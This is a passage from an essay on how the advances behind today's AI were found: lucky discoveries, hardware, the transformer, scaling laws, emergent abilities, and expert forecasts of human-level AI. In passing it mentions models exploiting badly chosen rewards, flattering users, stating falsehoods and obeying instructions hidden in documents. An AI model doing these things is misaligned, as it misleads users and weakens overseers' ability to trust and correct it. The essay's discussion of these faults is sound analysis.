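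The well-organised networks in these experiments came either from hand-design or from people choosing pictures they liked, so neither kind came from blind search. Lehman and Stanley reduced forgetting by adding a term to the training error that pushed a new network toward the better organisation. If that works more widely, the remedy for badly directed search may be to direct it better. Even a good network lost its organisation when the new slope was too far from the old one, so the order of learning also matters.

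Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes abandoning direction altogether. Zare argues that false statements, flattery and the exploitation of badly chosen rewards all arise because developers train models on a stand-in for what they want. The proposed system, RECLAIM, uses no training error or human judges. Small computing units would vary at random and compete for limited computational energy in a world made of data, and those that processed information efficiently would survive.

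RECLAIM is a theoretical framework, and no experiment supports its predictions, which include reasoning by analogy and something like human intuition. It would also give up gradients, which keep the computation needed for training manageable, and return to sampling. No estimate is given to show that this could succeed with less than the enormous amount of computation needed to rerun evolution. Zare cites novelty search in support, but that method needed a well-chosen measure of behaviour and an enclosed maze.

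The claim that units could not cheat is true only in the narrow sense that, if nobody has set a goal, there is no goal to meet in an unintended way. Units would still survive by whatever means were easiest, as the parasites did in Tierra, and they would become intelligent only if every easier way of getting energy failed. The researcher would have to design the world so that those easier ways failed. Zare accepts that the rule for distributing energy is a designed criterion of selection, so RECLAIM would still be a search that people had set up to get intelligence, with less control over its direction.

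## How the advances behind today's AI were found

Before a computer can carry out a directed search, people have to find a good goal, kind of network and training method, and they may find these by luck. A chance discovery is a method or ability that nobody was looking for, and people can make one even when their overall aim is clear. If AI developers owe most of their progress to such discoveries, the argument that machine intelligence will not be designed still has some force, because the people trying to design it depend on luck.

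### How often research surprises its planners

Stories of lucky discoveries are easy to collect. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, gathered 118 of them, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who had studied the subject since the 1940s. Yaqub sorted them by whether the researchers had a target and by what their discovery solved.

Some researchers look for one thing and find another. Investigators of a wartime explosion noticed that mustard gas had lowered soldiers' white blood cell counts, which suggested a treatment for cancer. Others reach their goal by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had been trying for a decade to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. Wilhelm Röntgen had no particular problem in mind when he repeated another physicist's experiments and noticed the glow that led him to X-rays. A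 discovery can also come before the problem it solves. The French chemist Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in 1903, noticed that it held together, and later made safety glass.

Goodyear's kind of luck is the most relevant to AI, because he found what he was looking for. Yaqub also found people using the word "serendipity" for work that involved hardly any luck. Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug Salvarsan was the 606th preparation in a deliberate search, and each of the 605 before it had its own experiments.

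A collection like this cannot show how often accidents matter, because nobody collects the accidents that led nowhere. Merton also acknowledged that many of the stories were exaggerated, understated or apocryphal. He wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but never satisfied himself about most of them. One correspondent sent him a clipping and admitted to not knowing what was serendipitous about it.

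Sampat and Yaqub have called serendipity "a hypothesis, not a fact". *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to it on a large scale, by comparing grants from the US National Institutes of Health with the publications that resulted. The agency labels each grant with the diseases and research areas it concerns, about six on average. The researchers trained a program on the labelled grants, then used it to label the publications. They studied more than 1.2 million pairs of grant and publication, from about 91,000 grants awarded between 2008 and 2016. In 70% of the pairs, the publication had at least one label that the grant lacked. Merging similar labels, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", lowered the figure to 58%.

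Labelling mistakes could explain part of this. If a publication has six labels, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 47%. As a check, two experts classified 38 pairs by hand, without seeing which publication belonged to which grant. They agreed with the program on 33 pairs and judged that 22 of the 38 publications concerned a different disease from the grant.

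But an unexpected label does not show that a result was an accident. A cancer researcher whose paper also deals with diabetes may have planned it that way after receiving the grant. The labels also don't measure whether a result was important. Aslan and colleagues found that grants for problems the agency had picked itself were slightly more likely than other grants to lead to unexpected labels, so targeting research does not seem to prevent surprises. The rate of true accidents in medicine is unknown, but work in one area commonly produces results in another, and it would be odd if AI research had no such surprises.

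### Parts made for other purposes

The computer chips that train neural networks were first developed for video games. Drawing a moving scene and running a neural network both take an enormous number of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

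The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of luck "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. She argued that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the computers of its day, not because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for anyone to see what the methods could do. Hillis's company Thinking Machines sold highly parallel computers, but it went bankrupt in 1994. Cheap parallel computing depended on money from people who played video games, because AI researchers could not pay for its development.

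Researchers deliberately used graphics chips for neural networks, but it was an accident that the right hardware was already cheap. From 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia offered software, called CUDA, that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. In 2009, researchers at Stanford reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics chip than on an ordinary processor. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections, and in 2013 another team trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips. Hooker's idea also suggests that better approaches to AI may have lost because no popular product happened to need the same hardware.

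The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also came from a narrower project. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better way to translate. Earlier translation networks had to finish processing each word in a sentence before starting the next. The transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits graphics chips. The researchers trained their larger version on eight such chips for three and a half days, and it beat the best previous results in English-to-German translation.

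The transformer's designers wanted it to be fast, and it was. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, also reports tests on a grammar task and describes plans to extend it to images, audio and video, so the designers expected it to be useful beyond translation. Nothing in the paper suggests they expected it to become the basis of machines that write software or prove theorems.

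### Abilities that training did not aim at

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, to see whether it would learn anything useful for other tasks. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. Using that unit alone, they could classify film reviews correctly about 92% of the time, and they could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the unit's value.

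OpenAI said it was very surprised by the result. Still, the researchers had chosen text full of opinions and planned to test for sentiment. They had hoped prediction would teach the network something like this, but had not expected to find it in one place. The company then took the idea further with its GPT models, which learned from much more varied text.

GPT-3, from 2020, became known for learning from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. A user could write a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, and the model would usually continue with the right translation, without any change to its parameters. Nobody had trained it specifically to do this. But OpenAI had tried something similar with GPT-2 a year earlier, and the GPT-3 researchers wrote that the ability might well improve with size. They trained eight models of different sizes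 to test this. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got such sums right only about half the time. The researchers had predicted that larger models would do better, but they probably had not predicted such a large improvement.

Step-by-step prompting gets a language model to write out its working before it answers. This improves results on many problems, partly because each written step gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. According to a popular account, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, discovered the technique, and posts from July 2020 support this. Players got characters in the game to solve arithmetic problems by making them explain each step, and shared the results on Twitter and the forum 4chan.

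The players' early discovery was not the origin of the later research. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues had trained networks to write out the reasoning for algebra problems. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google built on that work, and in January 2022 they made the technique famous as "chain-of-thought prompting". They gave a large model eight worked examples, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough to prompt this kind of reasoning. The history of AI would probably look much the same without the players, because researchers reached the trick they had stumbled on by looking for ways to improve reasoning.

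### A forgotten run and a joke

The best story of an accidental discovery in AI is about "grokking". Researchers at OpenAI gave small networks part of a table of arithmetic results, such as division in a number system that wraps around at 97, and tested them on the rest. A network would memorise its part within about a thousand training steps but still fail on the rest. Researchers would normally stop training at that point, but if training continued, sometimes for hundreds of times as long, the network suddenly began to get the unseen answers right.

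MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, had accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. Evidence for such stories is rarely better than this, because the journalist had spoken to the people involved, though some years later. The discovery was truly accidental, but it has mattered more to people who study how networks learn than to developers of large models, who do not train them on small tables of sums for a thousand times longer than seems necessary.

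People also often quote Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors. In a short 2020 paper, he tried five variants of one of the transformer's layers and found that some predicted text slightly better than the usual version. He offered no explanation, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Many later language models use one of his variants.

Shazeer's joke is about not understanding why the layer worked, rather than about finding it by luck. He was looking for a better layer and tested each candidate on a list. Ehrlich found Salvarsan in much the same way. Much of neural network design comes from this sort of work, which needs a good test and some idea of what to try, but no theory of why the best candidate works.

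### Reasoning as a target

Developers knew what they wanted by the time they turned step-by-step reasoning into a training method. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that GPT-4 was good at using written-out reasoning, and that this motivated the work that produced reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to good answers. In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked", which suggests that researchers had been trying it for a while. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, says that reasoning models have been at the core of improvements in AI for the last two years.

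The most discussed surprise in this work came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained further without examples of good reasoning, rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to stop, reconsider and try another approach. DeepSeek highlighted a passage in which the model interrupted its solution to write about an "aha moment".

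Zichen Liu and colleagues soon reported that the model DeepSeek had started from already wrote such passages before it was trained with any reward. It could have learned to do so from its training text, since people reconsider in writing too, and DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues also traced part of the growth in length to a quirk in the training formula, which penalised long wrong answers too little.

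In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University raised a broader doubt about whether training models to reason gives them new abilities. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Reasoning models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 80% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem. Researchers at Nvidia answered the next month that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the original model never found in any number of attempts they tried.

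The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A mathematician who gets a proof right every time can build on it, but one who gets it right once in a hundred tries can do so only if someone checks all hundred. Either way, DeepSeek had set out to make a model reason better but did not choose how the model would do it.

The table sorts the cases by how much people had planned them. "Partly planned" means people were looking for something close to what they got, or deliberately put someone else's product to a new use.

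| Advance | What people wanted | What they did not plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | Better games | Cheap hardware for AI | Partly planned |
| Transformer | Better and faster translation | A basis for general models | Partly planned |
| Sentiment neuron | Useful knowledge from predicting text | A single unit for sentiment | Partly planned |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | A model that could do many tasks | How much size would help | Partly planned |
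| Step-by-step prompting, players | A game character that could do sums | A general technique | Unplanned |
| Step-by-step prompting, researchers | Better reasoning | Little | Planned |
| Grokking | Networks that learn arithmetic | Success long after memorising | Unplanned |
| Shazeer's layers | More accurate predictions | Little, though he could not explain the result | Planned |
| Reasoning models such as o1 | Better reasoning | Little | Planned |
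| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Better reasoning | Some of its habits | Partly planned |

Most of these cases are well known because something about them was surprising, so they probably exaggerate the role of chance. People don't tell stories about the thousands of experiments in which a researcher adjusted a setting, hoped for a small improvement and got one. There must also be many forgotten runs that produced nothing useful. Even so, only two of the cases, the players' trick and grokking, were unplanned, and neither was essential to today's systems.

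### Predicting results before the run

Scaling laws are the strongest evidence against the idea that AI developers just got lucky. A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error, or loss, fell smoothly as the number of parameters N grew, provided there was enough data and training:

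loss ≈ (N₀/N)^0.076

N₀ is a measured constant. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. With formulas like this one, developers could train cheap models first and use the results to estimate how well a very expensive one would perform.

Kaplan and colleagues had measured the scaling law rather than deriving it from a theory, and they got some of its consequences wrong. They advised spending most of any extra computation on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of data should grow just as fast as model size. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one with 280 billion using about the same computation, because they trained it on much more text.

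OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems. The company said that other abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a reasoning test on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 did well.

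Some people bet on scale before anyone published these laws. Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* describes a document that Dario Amodei wrote for his colleagues at OpenAI in 2017, two years before Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Amodei argued that making an intelligent machine is mostly a matter of providing "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" and training it in a rich environment. He had seen speech recognition improve with more data and computation, and he knew that animals with bigger brains tend to be smarter.

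Amodei compared the work to making snowflakes. Nobody can assemble them from bits of ice with tweezers, but they can form if someone sets the temperature, pressure and humidity correctly. Hillis had used snowflakes in 1988 to make the opposite point, that emergence gives a builder no guidance. By 2017 Amodei could name the conditions to control, including the training target, the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the amount of experience.

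Amodei said in 2026 that the technology had developed roughly as he expected, within a year or two, though he would not have predicted its particular strength in programming (Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He had written his prediction down in advance, and OpenAI acted on it, so his claim doesn't rest only on memory. People who run successful companies have reasons to remember their success as foresight, just as journalists have reasons to prefer stories of accidents.

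In the same interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. That was not quite right, because in October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues had fitted S-shaped curves to such training and used the early part of a very long run to predict the rest. Still, there was much less public evidence of predictability for reinforcement learning than for training on text.

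### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Although loss falls smoothly, some abilities seem to appear all at once. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They listed dozens of tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored near zero or near chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

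Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of a perfect answer |
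|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Counting correct digits would show steady improvement from one model to the next, while counting only perfect answers would show almost no improvement across the first three models and then a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for close answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the jumps mostly disappeared.

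This explains the jumps, but they still matter, because a bank can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. To predict when a model will be useful for a task, a researcher would need to know how p improves with scale and how many steps the task requires, and for most real tasks nobody knows either.

Later work found that scoring is not the whole explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed the same year that researchers can sometimes predict a jump. They trained small models further on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size, and used the results to predict the jump in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. Grokking also turned out to involve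 gradual change. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned addition in a wrap-around number system and found that the necessary mechanism had been forming well before the network's test score rose.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses on its own internal code, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. The difference looks small, but Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began once it had a model at about 0.76.

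Part of the reason may be that a small gain in the reliability of each step greatly improves the odds of getting a long answer right. A proof with a thousand steps has a 0.004% chance of being right if each step is 99% reliable, and a 37% chance if each is 99.9% reliable. But this is an explanation after the fact. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know which. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

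The curve is open to some doubt. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries its shape could be an artefact of the measurement, which Zvi thinks is possible but unlikely. He also reports that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). None of this affects Yudkowsky's point. Developers planned the improvement in prediction and could forecast it, but the particular abilities that came with it often surprised even people who were sure that something would come.

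### Algorithms, computation and data

Researchers have also tried to work out which advances contributed most. They usually measure a new method by the computation it saves, so one that reaches the same loss with a seventh of the computation is a sevenfold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated such gains from 103 transformers and 127 other models. The total gain from better methods over nine years was about 20,000-fold, and the transformer alone gave a gain of about sevenfold. Since gains multiply, the transformer's share is log 7 ÷ log 20,000, or about 20%, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

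That would leave most of the gain to a long series of smaller improvements, but researchers who looked for them could not find enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much worse small models became when well-known improvements were removed. Together these improvements accounted for less than a factor of ten, and others described in the literature for less than another factor of ten. Combined, they explain a gain of less than 100-fold, out of a total of about 22,000-fold.

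Most of the missing gain came from methods whose value depends on scale. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated that the advantage was about 77 times at the amounts of computation used in 2017, and it should be larger for today's models. With this effect included, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the transformer. The difference between an early transformer and a modern one, however, did not grow with scale.

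These figures are rough because they extrapolate from small experiments to large models. If they are right, progress up to 2023 depended less on a steady supply of lucky tricks than on one deliberate invention, whose advantage grew as companies spent more on computation. Its inventors knew it was faster than what came before, but they could not have measured how that advantage would grow at scales nobody had tried.

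The balance seems to have shifted since. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train; public estimates had usually been too high.

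He compared several models' loss after training on text with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also improved from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss. Much of the recent progress therefore came from reinforcement learning, the part of training that developers had aimed most directly at particular abilities.

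Patel credits data instead. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he describes companies paying hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. He calculates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or pieces of words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Developers of open models also stay within months of the leaders. He argues that this would be hard if secret training tricks mattered most, since rivals can learn from a model's answers but not from its hidden settings. However, tricks also spread when researchers change employers, and many companies publish theirs. If Patel is right, recent progress looks even less accidental, because companies had to decide which skills models should learn and pay for the examples.

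Algorithms and computation are also hard to separate, because researchers need computers to find algorithms. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. He uses a simple model of it:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

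Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling computation alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both makes progress twice as fast. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not. The evaluation group METR had estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration was due to AI doing the research. Tadepalli concludes that the share was less than half, because the company probably gave its researchers more computation at the same time.

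This kind of research resembles the directed searches it improves, and developers rely less on chance as they run more tests. OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

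## What the route implies for forecasts

Any forecast of when machines will match human intelligence depends on an assumption about how they will get there, because some routes leave much more to measure along the way than others. Writing a mind by hand would first require a theory of thinking. Nobody can tell how far away such a theory is until somebody has it, just as nobody watching Roitblat's domino solver can tell when the insight will come. Once the theory existed, a working program might follow quickly, so people who expect hand-design should expect little warning.

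Directed search is easier to follow from outside, because it uses computers and data that people can count. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, combine three trends. The computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these give yearly growth of

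1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten and call the combined quantity "effective compute". If the trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion.

That forecast covers only the inputs to the search. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, AI will improve at a steady pace. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will multiply tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. The inputs may also run short. One estimate is that developers will use up high-quality human text later this decade, although models can produce new training data by practising on tasks and in simulations.

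A forecaster can put a rough date on blind search too. Cotra estimates that rerunning evolution would take 10¹⁵ times as much computation as training a leading model. Better learning algorithms would not help with a literal rerun, so only cheaper hardware and higher spending could close the gap. Together they would close it in about 26 years, but by then spending would have to be more than 20 billion times what it is now. Cheaper hardware alone would take 85 years.

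If machine intelligence emerges unintentionally, forecasters have nothing to extrapolate. Vinge gave a range of dates, but he did not say how many connected computers a network would need to wake up, and without that number nobody can predict a date from the growth of the Internet.

### Six expectations from 2010

Salamon and colleagues worked out what forecasters should expect if efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles. The table compares their six expectations with the record so far.

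| Expectation if intelligence is highly intelligible | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI comes from a conceptual breakthrough, rather than from gradually adding hardware or special tricks | Mixed. The transformer was a breakthrough, but its advantage grew as companies added hardware |
| It comes without much warning | Partly wrong. Developers predicted the fall in error, but not which abilities would come with it |
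| If progress comes through neuroscience, brain-inspired AI arrives before anyone can emulate a whole brain | Right so far, though most recent advances did not come from neuroscience |
| Superhuman AI is much better than people at designing AI | Open. AI does a growing share of the work |
| AI therefore improves rather suddenly once it passes the human level | Open |
| People can understand AI well enough to build transparent systems and demonstrate that they are safe | Has not happened |

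They also listed what to expect if intelligence is not very intelligible. Progress would be gradual, and the technology would be a black box. Developers would copy tricks from the brain instead of repeating evolution's search, which would take a great deal of computation, and the result would be too complicated for anyone to prove in advance that it was safe or controllable. Apart from the copying, this describes the past decade well.

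Intelligence may still have simple principles. Salamon and colleagues use a single scale, with simple theories and transparent machines at one end and masses of tricks and opaque machines at the other. Developers have instead found a fairly simple training procedure that produces opaque machines. That combination explains why the record fits neither list completely. Developers could plan ahead and scale up because the procedure was simple, but nobody could prove much about the opaque machines it produced.

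Salamon and colleagues leaned slightly toward intelligibility, so they also leaned toward a relatively abrupt rise past the human level. The gradual progress since 2010 does not refute this, because they expected the abrupt rise to come from AI that designs better AI, which has only recently begun.

### What experts expected

In 2006 many of the field's leading researchers met at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers asked them when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who voted, 21% said never, 29% said in 100 years or more, and 6% thought people already understood them well enough. Of the 123 who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

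Müller and Bostrom (2016) first published a selection of these results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside a survey of their own. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies. Recipients had attended one of two sets of conferences, belonged to the Greek AI association, or were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. The survey asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

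| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science, the study of how minds work | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental functions in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods taken from computer models of the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knew | 32.5% |
| Simulated evolution | 29.0% |
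| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The top three choices all depend on working out how thinking is organised. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets came just behind, and developers later combined these three to make today's systems. About a third of respondents expected help from methods that were then completely unknown. The transformer, invented in 2017, partly fits that description, but it is a kind of neural network, which was already on the list.

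The percentages depend heavily on who answered. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on general AI and 10% in the Greek association. Among the conference group, 46% selected whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), but none of the most cited researchers did. Müller and Bostrom also attached little importance to the particular options, and included the question partly to get respondents to think about what such a machine would involve before they gave a date.

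The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the years they gave. Someone waiting for cognitive science to explain the mind should have had different reasons for their dates than someone counting on faster computers, and probably different dates. Most respondents may have been reporting a general impression instead of reasoning from a route.

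Twelve years later AAAI (2025), a society of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so that figure probably comes from fewer than 475 people. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 62% of those thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit statements by rules, as Cyc did. Of the 31% who answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, 35% called artificial evolution a promising route.

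The 76% is weaker evidence for a missing breakthrough than it looks. AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing. A researcher who thought developers would have to add reinforcement learning or better memory could have answered "unlikely" without expecting a new theory of intelligence. The answers on symbolic techniques are also hard to score. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, which is symbolic software, but Lean only checked the steps, and a trained network found most of them.

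### Whether new ideas are needed

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the convolutional network, is the best-known researcher who thinks present methods will fall short. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*), he said human-level AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he considers this a scientific problem that companies cannot solve just by scaling up.

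LeCun's argument starts from what a network has to predict. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. Scientists handle this problem by leaving detail out, as when they predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. LeCun wants machines to learn such simplified descriptions. In his design, one network turns its input into a description and another predicts the next description. The main difficulty is stopping the first network from giving the same description of everything, which would make prediction easy but useless. A machine with a good model could work out the consequences of its actions and plan in unfamiliar situations.

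He admits he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text. He had spent at least ten years trying to make it work for video, because he expected machines to learn about the world that way. His argument is mainly about the physical world, so it could be right about robots even if language models come to do nearly all desk work. He now runs a company pursuing his alternative, which gives him a stake in the answer.

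Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to invest, but he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research.

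Sutskever thinks models' main weakness is that they generalise "dramatically worse than people". Evolution could have prepared people to see and move about, which their ancestors needed to do for hundreds of millions of years, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. People still learn them reliably from far fewer examples than a model needs. He infers that people have some better general way of learning, not just a large stock of inherited tricks. If he is right, there is still a simple principle to find, as McCarthy thought, and finding it could bring rapid progress.

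LeCun's and Sutskever's views imply very different amounts of warning for forecasters. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. An idea of that importance could therefore appear without any visible rise in spending. He also said he had ideas about generalisation that he could not discuss freely. LeCun thinks a small team working in secret could never solve the problem, because hard problems need a whole scientific community. He said an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, citing deep learning as an example.

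Patel observed that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computation, and Sutskever agreed. This history suggests that outsiders may not notice the next such idea when somebody has it, but will probably see the large training runs that show it works.

LeCun's machine would learn its descriptions from data, and Sutskever is looking for a better way for machines to learn, so neither is proposing a return to hand-design. If they are right, people will have to understand learning better before they can build general intelligence, but they still won't have to write down how thinking works.

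The opposing case is that developers can keep extending the methods they have. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that training a network on text and then fine-tuning it is not enough for human-level AI. But they think the present approach may evolve fairly smoothly into one that is enough, with developers adding stages of training, memory and tools instead of replacing the core. Models invent statements, follow instructions hidden in documents and misjudge risks. These looked like basic faults, but they have become less common with each generation. Genewein and colleagues do not rule out that fixing some of them will require a major change.

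OpenAI's leaders are more confident. In September 2026, Brockman suggested that GPT-6 Astra might turn out to be the first AGI, which implies that existing methods were enough. Two months later, Pachocki forecast that further abilities would appear as the same prediction error kept falling.

Results since Sutskever's interview favour the extenders. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. However, a computer can check or test much of the answer in these tasks, and LeCun's and Sutskever's doubts are mostly about learning where no such check exists.

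The disagreement will be hard to settle. The Decoder (2025) reports that Sutskever later clarified his view, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Continued progress therefore cannot refute him unless he says what the missing thing would let a machine do. The other side can also avoid refutation by calling almost any new method an addition to the old ones.

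### Programs that improve programs

If new ideas are needed, they may not have to come from people. In 2025, two systems used language models to search for better programs, including parts of the software that AI runs on.

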